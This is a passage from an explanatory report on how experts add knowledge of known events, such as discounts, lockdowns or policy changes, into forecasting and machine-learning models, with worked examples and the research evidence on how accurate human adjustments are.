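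Working teams seem to write down even less. For the 2025 focus groups, Leest and colleagues held seven sessions with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Their catalogue of what the teams systematically recorded includes customer groups, valid ranges, table freshness and model versions, but not expected events. To find out whether a campaign or holiday had caused a shift, people asked an analyst or another colleague who knew the business.

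Teams in two of the seven sessions had turned their domain knowledge into explicit rules. In five, at least part of what counted as correct output existed only in people's heads, and people found errors by noticing something odd. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Seven sessions are too few to estimate how common this is elsewhere, and most of the teams said their monitoring was at an early stage.

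Writing the knowledge down can also expose disagreements. Data scientists in the sessions tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the true rate in the population, while business staff looked at whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted. The two groups could agree that a campaign had started and still fill in the response field differently. One team planned to write its own scenarios describing how the model should behave in particular situations, but had difficulty deciding which of the endless possible situations were worth the effort.

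## How can a known event be entered into the model itself?

A scenario becomes useful only once the data have started to change. A shop that knows its student discount will start on Monday can act earlier by changing the model's forecast before the first discounted sale. This is an intervention, in which an expert directly changes a model's beliefs to account for an event.

The statisticians Mike West and Jeff Harrison worked out how to enter known events into a forecasting model in the 1980s. Their 1986 paper, *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, combines a monitor of forecasting performance with a method that automatically rejects outliers and adapts the model to abrupt changes. Their 1989 follow-up, *Subjective intervention in formal models*, treats the forecaster as part of the forecasting system, because some events will always go beyond what the model allows for.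 It derives formulas for adding what the forecaster knows in advance.

Both papers deal with quantities that change over time, such as a shop's weekly sales. The method is easier to follow for sales than for churn because sales outcomes are known within days.

### A level that can move

A state-space model assumes that the data are noisy measurements of something unobserved, called the state. In the simplest version, the state is the level of sales, meaning what the shop would sell in an average week under present conditions:

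sales = level + noise, with variance V

next week's level = this week's level + drift, with variance W

Noise covers chance ups and downs that have no effect on later weeks, and drift covers lasting changes. The model describes its belief about the level by a normal distribution with mean m and variance R, which already includes the latest drift. When the week's sales y arrive, the model updates this belief:

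K = R / (R + V)

new mean = m + K × (y − m)

new variance = (1 − K) × R

The gain, K, is the share of the forecast error that the model adds to its estimate of the level. It is large when that estimate is uncertain and small when sales are noisy. This update rule is the Kalman filter with a single state.

### One discount, entered in different ways

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The shop's model predicts a level of 100, with a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 16. The marketing department expects the discount to add 30, with a variance of 100, so it is about 95% sure that the effect will lie between 10 and 50. Sales in the discount week are 140.

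If nobody enters the discount, the gain is 4/20 = 0.2, so the level moves by a fifth of the forecast error of 40, to 108.

The shop could instead enter the discount as a permanent change by adding the expected effect and its variance to the level before the week begins, which gives a mean of 130 and a variance of 104. The gain is now 104/120 = 0.87 and the surprise is only 10, so the level becomes 138.7.

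The shop could instead enter the discount as a temporary effect, a second state that counts only while the discount runs. The model again forecasts 130, with a variance of 4 + 100 + 16 = 120. The level and the effect each move by a share of the surprise proportional to their variance. The level moves by 4/120 of it, to 100.3, and the effect moves by 100/120, to 38.3.

| How the shop enters the discount | Forecast for the discount week | Level afterwards | Forecast for the next week without a discount |
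|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 108 | 108 |
| By hand, on top of the model's forecast | 130 | 108 | 108 |
| As a permanent change in the level | 130 | 138.7 | 138.7 |
| As a separate temporary effect | 130 | 100.3 | 100.3 |

Planners often adjust the forecast as in the second row, and banks make similar adjustments to the outputs of their models. This improves the forecast for the discount week, but the model still receives sales of 140 with no information about the discount, so it estimates the level incorrectly.

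The permanent and temporary versions fit the discount week equally well. Both forecast 130 with the same variance, and both estimate underlying sales for that week at 138.7 afterwards. A Bayes factor based on that week's sales therefore cannot favour either version, so the choice depends entirely on what the expert knows. The two forecasts still agree if the discount continues for another week, and differ only when it ends.

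The temporary version also gives the shop an estimate of the discount's effect, 38.3 with a variance of about 17 instead of 100, which can serve as the prior next autumn.

### Acting before an event or after a surprise

In *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, Oakley (2019) describes West and Harrison's method and applies it to hospital patients. It distinguishes feedforward interventions, which anticipate an event, from feedback interventions, which correct the model after its forecasts get worse.

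A feedforward intervention adds a quantity with mean h and variance H to the state. The permanent discount above had h = 30 and H = 100. A forecaster who knows that an event will happen but not the size or direction of its effect can set h to zero and raise only the variance. Oakley's model forecast the hourly urine output of patients after heart surgery, to warn of kidney failure. Clinicians sometimes give such patients extra fluids, and the response varies widely. In one patient's record, chosen as an example, the ordinary model never recovered after fluids were given at hour 70, while a version with increased variance adapted quickly. Oakley could not include such treatments in the main evaluation because the hospital's data did not include the strength of the fluids.

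Feedback interventions depend on a monitor that compares the routine model's forecast with one from an alternative model that allows for larger errors. The Bayes factor measures support for the routine model over the alternative, so a low value is evidence against the routine model. Oakley's monitor raises an alarm when the factor falls below 0.135.

The monitor also multiplies the Bayes factors of successive observations to catch slower deterioration. Values of 0.4 and 0.3 in two consecutive weeks give a product of 0.12, which triggers an alarm, although neither value would alone. Whenever the running product rises above 1, the monitor starts over, so a long series of good forecasts cannot hide a recent failure. It can also raise an alarm when the product has stayed slightly below 1 for too long.

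When the monitor raises an alarm, an outlier and the start of a lasting change look the same. The automatic response allows for both by ignoring the latest observation and greatly increasing the variance of the state. In the sales example, if nobody had entered the discount, sales of 140 would be nine standard deviations above the forecast and would trigger an alarm. The level would stay at 100, with a variance of, say, 104. The next week, the level would jump to 134.7 if sales were 140 again, or stay at 100 if sales were 100.

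So feedback works for either outcome even if no one knows about the discount, but the correction comes a week late, after the shop has ordered too little stock. If the shop enters the discount beforehand, sales of 140 are within one standard deviation of the forecast and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Amazon's synthetic observations

*Challenges in Achieving Explainability & Control with Supply Chain Forecasts* (Guha, Jang and Tambalotti, 2025) describes a state-space system that Amazon has used since 2020 to forecast total demand. Planners rely on the forecasts to decide how much capacity to build, how much stock to buy and how many people to hire.

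The system divides year-on-year growth into a permanent trend and transitory fluctuations, with separate terms for shocks to a single month, such as an internet outage. Suppose growth in one product group jumps from 10% to 50%. The model will normally treat most of the jump as transitory, because sudden jumps have seldom lasted in the past. If the planners know that a lasting policy change caused it, they add a synthetic observation, which is an invented data point about the trend:

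trend growth = log(1.50) + error, with variance σ²

The planners choose σ² to express how sure they are, and the model weighs their statement against the real data as if it were another noisy measurement. They can add a second synthetic observation for a date five years ahead, stating that growth will have returned to 10% by then. Product groups share some trends, so one statement also changes the forecasts for related groups.

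Amazon's forecasters enter other teams' plans in the same way. If a team plans faster delivery, the forecasters set future delivery times to the planned values and compare the resulting demand forecast with the one the model gives without the plan. They also check whether the plan is realistic by comparing it with the delivery times the model would have predicted by itself.

West and Harrison's intervention makes the model less certain so that its estimate can move, whereas a synthetic observation in the simple sales model can only make it more certain. If the marketing department stated before the discount week that the level would be 130, with a variance of 100, the model's estimate would move only from 100 to 101.2, because its own variance is just 4. To move it most of the way to 130, the department would have to claim far more certainty than it has. Synthetic observations fit Amazon's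 case better, because the data show total growth clearly but not how much of it is permanent.

Guha and colleagues demonstrate the method on US inflation. In early 2023, their system predicted that core inflation would fall more slowly than it did, as did Prophet (a widely used forecasting tool) and three pretrained AI models. Professional forecasters did better because they took expected Federal Reserve policy into account. In a quarterly survey, they predicted on average that core inflation would be around 3% in a year's time. When Guha and colleagues entered this figure as a synthetic observation, their system's forecast came closer to what happened. Its forecast for clothing prices also changed, although the survey had not asked about clothing. That forecast became more accurate in the long run but somewhat less accurate in the short run.

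This is a single episode that the authors chose knowing how it had turned out. If the professionals had been wrong, the same procedure would have made the forecast worse. Guha and colleagues write that synthetic observations work well in production but require substantial manual work and expertise. They do not report how much the planners' interventions improve accuracy.

### Event variables and holiday terms

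A simpler way to enter a known event is to add an event variable, an input that equals 1 during the event and 0 otherwise. The model estimates from past occurrences how much the outcome changes when the variable is 1. The temporary effect in the sales example is the coefficient of such a variable. For a permanent change, the variable switches to 1 and stays there, which makes it a step function. Amazon's system includes both kinds of variable.

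Almost any machine-learning model can take an event variable. The shop could add a column to its churn data that records whether a rival's campaign was running. But the column helps only if the training data contain earlier campaigns and the labels that followed them.

Prophet, which Facebook released in 2017, made event variables easy to use for people without much statistical training. It forecasts a series as the sum of a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. The user supplies a list of holidays with their past and future dates, and can include the days around each one. Prophet gives every holiday its own effect, with a normal prior centred on zero. It can therefore learn the effect of Black Friday from earlier years, but its central estimate for the effect of an event that has never happened before is zero. In Guha and colleagues' tests on inflation data, Prophet was roughly as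 accurate as the newer models, and no model was best on all four price series.

### Pretrained models that accept future inputs

Time-series foundation models are neural networks that developers train once on a large collection of time series and then apply to new ones without further training. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), some earlier models could use outside inputs only after extra training for the task, while the most recent ones infer an input's effect from the history they receive with the request.

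In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon forecasting model that lets users enter future values they already know, such as planned events, holidays and promotions. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, they measured skill as the average percentage improvement over repeating the last season's values. Chronos-2 scored about five percentage points above the strongest rival. About four points of its skill came from adding related series and outside inputs to the history of the series being forecast.

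Such a model suits the shop if it has run several student discounts before, but is less suited to the first one. In *CovNovBench*, Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested six current models, including Chronos-2, on 88,476 series from medicine and river monitoring. They compared ordinary cases with cases in which the planned action was new to the series, either because its value lay outside the past range or because that type of action had never occurred. Error was higher for new actions in 52 of 54 comparisons. The increase was smallest on real hospital data, while in a simulation of cancer treatment, error was 24 to 57 times higher when patients received their first treatment. The models' predictions of whether the outcome would rise or fall were often little better than chance.

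The shop's marketing department could fill this gap with its estimate of 30, but *Chronos-2* (2025), an earlier report on the model, states that the model accepts only numbers and categories as inputs. A user can enter the dates of a discount but has no obvious way to enter a belief about an effect the model has never seen. Pan and colleagues suggest giving models a written description of the action and its expected effect, or examples from other series in which the action occurred.

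Even a long history of discounts can mislead a model. If the shop has always run them in September, when students buy more anyway, the model will attribute some of the September demand to the discount and overestimate the effect of a discount in March. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four current models for this error on simulated data in which the true effect of the action was 1. When a hidden cause drove both the action and the outcome, Chronos-2's estimate was on average 0.77 higher than when the action was random. No method could have avoided the error entirely from those data. But when Bai also supplied the past and future values of the hidden cause, ordinary regression removed the error completely, while Chronos-2 removed less than half of it.

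Bai then trained models further on a few thousand simulated series in which the actions were set independently. The best training method cut the error by 52–61% and made ordinary forecasts only 1–3% less accurate. Until such training is common, planners should not treat the difference between forecasts with and without a discount as the effect of the discount.

Future inputs can also be wrong, for example when a supplier delays a promotion. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, a 2026 comparison of models for electricity demand, found that a version of Chronos-2 with extra training on the task was the most accurate when future inputs were exact or slightly noisy. As the noise increased, an older type of network called TimesNet became more accurate than Chronos-2.

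### French electricity demand during lockdown

The COVID-19 lockdowns were a severe test because people knew their date but had little idea of their effect. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) compared several ways of adapting a model like those the electricity company EDF uses. The model adds up separate curves for inputs such as temperature and time of year. Before the lockdown, its average error was 1.39%.

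To make the model adaptable, the researchers froze the curves and used a Kalman filter to adjust one multiplier for each curve. In some versions, they also greatly increased the variance of the multipliers on the date the lockdown began. They did not specify which direction the multipliers would move, so this is a feedforward intervention with h = 0. The table gives the average percentage error.

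| Method | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter without drift | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| The same, with the lockdown date entered | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter with drift | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with the lockdown date entered | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Changes copied from Italy | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Changes copied from Italy, then adjusted to French data | 2.81% | 1.72% |

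Entering the date reduced the first month's error by about a quarter for the filter with drift and by more than 40% for the filter without drift. This is good evidence that a date alone can be valuable, but it comes from one very large event, analysed afterwards. The researchers set the date at 16 March, a day before the official lockdown, because consumption had already changed by then. A forecaster working at the time might have entered the date a day late.

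Extra variance lets a model learn quickly, but on the first day it has no new data to learn from. The researchers therefore used Italy, where a national lockdown had begun a week earlier. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes, scaled for country size, to the French model. Over the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with this method, 2,674 with the filter that had drift and the date entered, and 3,005 without adaptation.

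The borrowed knowledge then went out of date because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. By the second period, the model with the copied changes had about twice the error of the unadapted model. The problem disappeared when the researchers also adjusted the model to French data as it arrived. An expert's estimate can therefore be useful even if it is accurate for only a few days, provided the model can later be corrected with new data.

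A later competition shows that an intervention can affect forecasts many months afterwards. de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, forecast electricity demand at an undisclosed location in January and February 2021. They tried adding a March 2020 break to four types of model. With drift, the break improved three of the four. Without drift, it reduced the linear model's error from 15.7 to 14.4 megawatts but raised the additive model's from 17.0 to 28.4 and also made the other two less accurate. These three probably did worse because they relied mainly on the ten unusual months after the break and could not give the latest weeks more weight. The best single model, with an error of 11.2 megawatts, had a large drift throughout and no dated break.

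The competition entry also suggests how to use interventions with other machine-learning models. For a neural network, de Vilmarest and Goude froze every layer except the last, which they adjusted with the Kalman filter. The shop could in principle do something similar with its churn model. It could enter a rival's campaign at once, but would have to wait for labels to find out whether the change was right.

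### How an entered event can cause errors later

An event can be counted twice in a forecast. Suppose the sales model has an event variable for the student discount, with an estimated effect of 38, and a planner who does not know this adds 30 by hand. The forecast is then 168 instead of about 138. A manual adjustment also double-counts the discount if it takes place every September and the model's seasonal pattern already includes its effect.

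Past events can also make a forecast's range too wide. Olavson's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* describes a team at Google that tried to plan its stock of server parts from purely statistical forecasts. Product launches had caused jumps in past demand, so the model allowed for similar jumps at any time, and the team would have had to triple its safety stock. Yet the internal customers often knew when launches were coming. If planners had added the announced launches to that range, they would have stocked for launches twice.

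Google never deployed the forecasts. Instead, it moved to a process in which people compare customers' forecasts with statistical ones and, where necessary, remove unusual events from the history. Safety stock fell to 60% of its original level, although the team also changed several other things, including what it forecast. Removing past launches is safe only as long as customers keep announcing new ones, because the narrower forecast range no longer allows for an unannounced launch.

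An event's data can distort later forecasts and later versions of the model unless someone removes or marks them. In the electricity competition, demand on 5 February had been unusually low in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a public holiday, so De Vilmarest and Goude lowered their forecast for that day. A week later they also corrected the recorded demand for 5 February, because their models used demand from a week earlier as an input and would otherwise have predicted low demand again.

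Retraining on data from an event can also make the model wrong after the event ends. Suppose half of the young customers in the churn model's next training set come from weeks when the rival's campaign was running, and 30% of them left, compared with 10% of the other half. The retrained model will give every young customer a 20% chance of leaving, which is too low during a campaign and too high at any other time. Deleting the campaign weeks would restore the 10%, but the shop would lose its only record of how customers behave in a price war. It is usually better to keep the rows and mark them with an event variable, so that the model can learn both rates.

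A planner can also be wrong about whether an event will last. The next table continues the sales example for one more week, assuming the discount has ended and there is no further drift. It shows the model's estimate of the level after that week's sales arrive. In the last row, the planner was unsure and entered half of the expected effect and half of the variance as permanent, and the rest as temporary.

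| How the planner entered the event | Sales return to 100 | Sales stay at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 120.7 | 139.3 |
| Temporary | 100.3 | 108.1 |
| Half and half | 106.8 | 132.8 |

A planner who enters a temporary event as permanent will order far too much stock for the following week, and the model's estimate of the level will still be about 20% too high after that. Entering a permanent event as temporary takes longer to correct. It barely increases the model's uncertainty about the level, so the model treats most of the continuing extra sales as noise. West and Harrison's monitor would raise an alarm in both cases, since sales would be at least seven standard deviations from the forecast. Splitting the effect between temporary and permanent is never the best choice in hindsight, but it brings the model fairly close to the right level within a week in either case.

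## What can an expert add after an alarm?

The interventions described so far require someone to think of an event and enter it. Software can instead detect a change and prompt a person for specific information about it. The person might supply the true outcome of a case, the cause of the change, a rule for similar cases, or a correction to the examples the model stores.

### Asking what kind of change occurred

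*Human-in-the-loop handling of knowledge drift* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes TRCKD (from "tracking knowledge drift"), a method for asking a person what caused the drift. The method is meant for personal assistants, programs that work out where their owner is, and with whom, from data such as GPS positions and nearby Bluetooth devices.

Their example is Ann, whose assistant has learned that her colleague Dave is her boss. If Dave moves to another office, different sensor readings indicate that he is nearby, but he is still Ann's boss. If Ann is promoted and Dave becomes her subordinate, the same readings now indicate that a subordinate is nearby rather than a boss.

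The assistant arranges its categories, called concepts, in a hierarchy, so every meeting with Dave is also a meeting with a boss. Knowledge drift is a change in this hierarchy. The table shows how TRCKD responds to each kind of change once Ann identifies it.

| Kind of change | Example | What TRCKD does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept drift | Dave moves to another office | Sets aside the old examples of "Dave" and keeps the ten most recent |
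| A concept disappears | Ann sells her holiday home | Deletes the concept's examples, stops predicting it, and attaches any concepts below it to the one above |
| A relation appears | Dave becomes a subordinate | Copies Dave's examples into "Subordinate" |
| A relation disappears | Dave stops being a boss | Removes Dave's examples from "Boss" |

A new concept can also appear, as when Ann buys a holiday home. Bontempelli and colleagues left this case out of their tests because a new label is enough to detect it.

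To detect a change, TRCKD compares an older and a recent window of labelled examples for each concept. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Cobb and Van Looveren adapted for known contexts. Two examples count as similar only if their inputs are close and their labels match, so the comparison responds to changes in P(Y|X) as well as in P(X). When the difference for any concept exceeds a threshold, TRCKD shows Ann part of the hierarchy with the affected concepts highlighted. She can deselect a concept that has not changed, and add or remove links between concepts.

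The assistant needs Ann's input because different changes can look alike for a while, even when the data are labelled. Suppose she visits another branch of her company and has lunch and dinner with its manager, Mary. In the data, Mary then looks like a friend. The pattern ends when Ann goes home, but an assistant that had added "Mary is a friend" to its hierarchy would need many more examples to correct the mistake.

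Her answer helps because the classifier decides by a majority vote of the stored examples most similar to the present situation. If it uses three, the closest examples at the first meeting after the promotion are all old meetings with Dave that count as meetings with a boss, so the assistant gets it wrong. It will keep making this mistake until at least two of the three closest examples are new. Treating the promotion as ordinary concept drift in "Boss" and "Subordinate" would discard most examples of both, including meetings with colleagues whose positions have not changed. If Ann reports what happened, the assistant can immediately reuse Dave's old examples under the right category.

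Bontempelli and colleagues tested TRCKD on artificial objects of different shapes, colours and sizes, on handwritten characters, and on newsgroup posts. They grouped the categories into hierarchies and inserted the changes themselves. They compared TRCKD with four nearest-neighbour methods, one of which kept all old examples while the others discarded them in different ways. They also built versions of TRCKD that inferred the kind of change without an expert's input.

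When every method was given the time of the change, TRCKD adapted best on all three data sets. When TRCKD had to detect four successive changes itself, it tended to beat the competitors, by up to ten percentage points of F1 on the artificial objects and five on the handwriting. It used an average of 1.54 questions per run. An automated method that estimated the hierarchy from the 70 most recent examples often detected changes that had not happened.

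The detector limits what the user can contribute. In the handwriting tests with a single change, detection worked poorly, so TRCKD had few opportunities to query the user and did no better than the versions that never did. A more sensitive detector reported about 15 changes in a handwriting stream that contained four, and Bontempelli and colleagues expect that users would soon lose interest in answering.

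These tests simulated users with a program that always answered correctly. Every example also arrived with its true label, which real assistants would often have to request, so 1.54 questions is a low estimate of the work. The equivalent question for the shop would be whether its own discount brought in the new young customers. TRCKD's detector needs churn labels, so it could not prompt that question in time.

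### Answering with a rule

A person who corrects a prediction often knows why it was wrong, but the corrected label doesn't include the reason. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that used to lend only to people over 30 and now lends to people over 26. A model trained on the old decisions may still reject applicants aged 27 to 30.

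Suppose the model copies the decision on the past applicant closest in age, and the bank's records include rejected applicants aged 27, 29 and 30. A loan officer sees the model reject a 28-year-old and changes the label to "approve". The model will now approve other 28-year-olds but still reject people aged 27, 29 and 30. The rule "the age limit is now 26" corrects all four ages before the bank has any new decisions on applicants aged 27, 29 or 30.

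Daly and colleagues apply such a rule without retraining. Their software changes the 28-year-old's recorded age to one just above the old limit, such as 31, and runs the model again. The model can still reject the applicant for another reason, such as a low income. A stricter mode, meant for legal requirements, applies the rule's decision directly. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) instead adds training examples that follow the rule and then retrains the model, so that the rule becomes part of it.

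In one of Daly and colleagues' tests, the model started with only 2% of the data and received corrections in batches of ten. Strict rules quickly overtook labels. The version that altered the inputs soon fell behind labels because the underlying model had learned too little. The "expert" was a program that had learned its rules from the entire data set, including the test cases, so the result shows what nearly ideal rules could achieve.

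Real experts' rules are less reliable. Nikitin and Kaski (2021), in *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, therefore treat each rule as weak evidence and combine many of them. Their software shows an expert a wrong prediction, asks for a rule, and then scores new cases as follows:

score = α × (model's prediction) + (1 − α) × (combined rules)

The software learns a weight for each rule from data. A rule counts for more when its weight is high and when the new case resembles the one that prompted the rule. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the software relies on the original model.

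Nikitin and Kaski first tried this on points in a square. In the old data, class A was at the bottom left and class B at the bottom right. In the new data, A was at the top right and B at the top left. A logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight line, had learned to put A on the left, so it misclassified every new point. Ten people wrote rules, mostly with two conditions. Their combined rules raised accuracy on the new data from 0% to 99.8% and kept it at 99.5% on the old data.

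Individually, seven people's rules were at least 98.5% accurate on the new data, while the other three people's were 1.5%, 47% and 50% accurate. Two of these three had seen only about 1% of the data. With simulated experts, who also had limited experience and could be wrong, accuracy on the new data was erratic, at 45% with 20 experts and 88% with 40.

When Nikitin and Kaski retrained the logistic regression on labels instead, it got almost all the new points right and almost all the old ones wrong. This comparison favours rules, because no straight line can separate all four groups. A small decision tree could have learned the pattern from the same labels.

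Their second study used ordinary language. Ten people wrote 281 rules to help a model trained on film reviews judge reviews of 25 kinds of product. A typical rule was that a review containing the word "funny" is positive. For some value of α, the method beat every alternative on four of the 25 kinds of product, and on most it was at least as good as labels. These results are somewhat generous, since a real user would have to choose α before seeing them.

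The best evidence from working experts comes from computer maintenance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, Nikitin and Kaski (2022) asked engineers which alerts and measurements made them suspect that a computer would soon fail. The engineers answered in plain language, and the researchers coded their answers as rules by hand. On historical data from 1,075 computers, three rules made no difference to the model's F1 score, but 20 raised it from 0.77 to 0.81. With 20 rules, the model found 77% of the problems instead of 69%, but it also raised slightly more false alarms.

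The engineers used the system for a year. In a field check, most of the predictions they investigated revealed a real problem, but the check did not compare the system with one that had no rules. The historical data covered only 21 days at one company, and the test cases were drawn at random from that data. The gain therefore shows that the engineers knew things the model had not learned, but not how well their rules hold up after an event.

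### Correcting the examples a model stores

Some expert knowledge is hard to write down as explicit rules. A quality engineer can see that a toothbrush is fine without being able to define "fine" in terms of pixels. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes an inspection system that the engineer can change by answering "normal" or "defect".

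They used PatchCore, a detector that learns only from pictures of good products. It divides each picture into 784 patches, describes each patch with a list of numbers, and stores a selection of the patches in a memory bank. For a new picture, it finds the patch that least resembles anything in the bank and raises an alarm if the difference is unusually large.

If the engineer says that a flagged product is normal, the software adds patches from its picture to the bank so that similar products will pass. It adds only patches that differ from the stored ones by more than a typical amount, a rule called the novelty gate. If the engineer finds a defect that the detector missed, the software deletes the five stored patches closest to the most unusual patch in the product's picture. Neither correction requires retraining.

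Abbas and colleagues tested the method on 15 kinds of product and material, scoring it on pictures not used in the corrections. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

- **Full memory bank:** Four categories improved significantly, including toothbrushes (from 0.83 to 0.93) and metal nuts (from 0.90 to 0.99). One category, a wire grid, became significantly worse. Without the novelty gate, four became worse.
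- **Bank built from only ten pictures:** Twelve categories improved significantly and none became significantly worse. Metal nuts rose from 0.68 to 0.93, which is better than the uncorrected full bank. Capsules made up only 37% of the gap to the full bank, even after about 80 reviews.

In the categories where results got worse, the detector still improved on the pictures the engineer had reviewed, because the bank now contained patches from those pictures. Anyone who checked only those pictures would have thought the corrections were working.

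Nearly all the benefit came from correcting false alarms. When Abbas and colleagues corrected only missed defects in toothbrushes, the score fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. Storing known defects in a second bank reduced the score for pills by 0.23. The method is therefore useful for harmless changes, such as new lighting or a new supplier's plastic, but cannot yet be used to train the detector to recognize a new kind of defect.

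No engineers took part in the tests. The simulation took its answers from the benchmark's labels, so they were always right, and it used the same labels to pick out the pictures that the detector had misjudged. A real engineer would have to look at correct alarms too, and would find missed defects only by checking products that had passed. The researchers' estimate of 13 to 20 minutes for an effective session is therefore probably too low. The benchmark data also did not change over time, so the tests show that corrections can fill gaps in a bank but do not yet show that the method can keep up with drift.

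A similar method works for image classifiers that compare each picture with stored examples called prototypes. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, compute a large set of almost equally good models in advance. When an expert rejects a prototype, the software takes seconds to find a model that doesn't use it, or to report that the set contains none. In tests on pictures of birds, cars and dogs, the models stayed about as accurate after as many as 100 random prototypes were removed. However, the models are chosen for being almost equally good on the training data, which guarantees little about their accuracy after concept drift.

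### What each answer requires and what a mistake costs

Labels require the least from an expert, but the model may learn slowly from them. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), labels from a simulated expert raised F1 on new data from 0.52 to about 0.65 after at least 4,000 retraining steps. The table compares labels with the other kinds of answer.

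| Answer | What the expert must know | What one answer affects | What a wrong answer does | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The true outcome of one case | That case and similar ones, after retraining | Little, if there are many other labels | Simulated experts |
| Cause of the change | What happened in the world | All examples of the affected concepts | Discards valid examples or files them under the wrong concept | A simulated user who was always right |
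| Rule | Which inputs matter, and how | Every case that meets the rule's conditions | Causes the same error in all those cases | Simulated experts, two studies with ten people each, and maintenance engineers |
| Correction of a stored example | Whether one product is normal | Every later picture with similar patches | Lets similar defects pass | A simulated engineer who was always right |

An expert can provide labels or correct stored examples only if they can see the outcome. A quality engineer can inspect a toothbrush immediately, but a shop that predicts churn doesn't find out until later which customers left. Soon after an alarm, the shop can therefore ask an expert only for a cause or a rule.

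Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) write in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that it is usually easier to say what a model should ignore than what it should use. They trained models on clothing pictures in which a decoy square indicated the correct answer, then tested them on pictures in which it did not. Without feedback, accuracy was 58%. Automatic feedback that penalised attention to the square raised it to 89%, while automatic feedback that rewarded attention to the right part of the picture left it at 58%. Both kinds of feedback worked on pictures of digits, but neither improved accuracy on skin images.

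A wrong answer does more harm when it affects more cases. Suppose the shop's own discount has raised the number of young customers to 4,000 out of 10,000, and a manager wrongly blames a rival and enters the rule that young customers now leave at a rate of 30%. The shop will then prepare for 1,200 departures instead of 400. One wrong label in a sample of 50 young customers changes the estimated rate by only two percentage points. The same answer can also do more harm in one model than in another. Calling a defective product normal can add up to 784 patches to PatchCore's bank, which is about 7% of a bank of 12,000 but ten times the size of the 78-patch bank built from ten pictures.

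A correct rule can also cause errors when software applies it too widely. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned simulated corrections to 299 answers into reusable rules. On 1,201 new questions, the F1 score for the values it derived rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But the system applied a rule from one family of questions to a neighbouring family of 17 questions about a class of drugs, and the score there fell from 100% to 5.9%.

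One safeguard is to test each rule before using it. *RuleChef* (2026) presents software that uses a language model to turn experts' corrections and comments into rules, and accepts a change only if it improves results on labelled cases set aside for testing. After concept drift, however, this test can reject a correct rule. For example, the bank's old decisions on applicants aged 27 to 30 would all count against the new age limit. The test needs labelled cases from after the change, and until those are available, users have to rely on the judgement of whoever wrote the rule.

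## How accurate is the event knowledge that people and language models supply?

Most of the tests described so far replaced the expert with a program that was always right, so they provide little evidence of how well real people judge events. The best evidence comes from demand planning, where companies use software to forecast each product's sales from its past sales. Planners then change some of these forecasts because they know about a coming promotion or another event. The company keeps the software's forecast, the planner's version and, a few weeks later, the actual sales, so researchers can check whether the planner's changes made the forecasts more accurate.

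### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is how much one step in the forecasting process improves accuracy. For a planner's adjustment, it is the software's error minus the planner's error. The table shows invented figures for four weeks at the shop.

| Week | Software | Planner | Sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student discount | 100 | 130 | 140 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
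| Ordinary week | 100 | 104 | 98 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Rival's sale | 100 | 80 | 84 | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| Second promotion | 100 | 150 | 110 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Average | | | | 17 | 15 | +2 |

The planner added only two units of accuracy per week on average because large gains and losses mostly canceled out.

If d is the change the forecast needed and a is the change the planner made, the adjustment helps only when

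|d − a| < |d|.

A planner's adjustment improves the forecast only if it moves it in the right direction and by less than twice the necessary amount. In the second promotion, the planner correctly expected sales to rise but added 50 when 10 was needed, which made the forecast less accurate than leaving it unchanged.

How much the planner's knowledge helps also depends on the software. A model that had already learned the student discount's effect would have forecast about 138. The planner's 130 would have made that forecast worse, even though the planner knew just as much.

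### Forecasts at four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

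*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, describes three manufacturers of medicines, food and household products that forecast monthly, and a retailer that forecast weekly. The figure of 60,000 overstates the amount of evidence, because most of those forecasts came from the retailer and its planners never adjusted them. Planners adjusted only about 12,900 of the 66,068 forecasts in the working paper. The table covers the manufacturers, whose planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts.

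| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Right direction, too small | 34% | 47% |
| Right direction, too large | 32% | 25% |
| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
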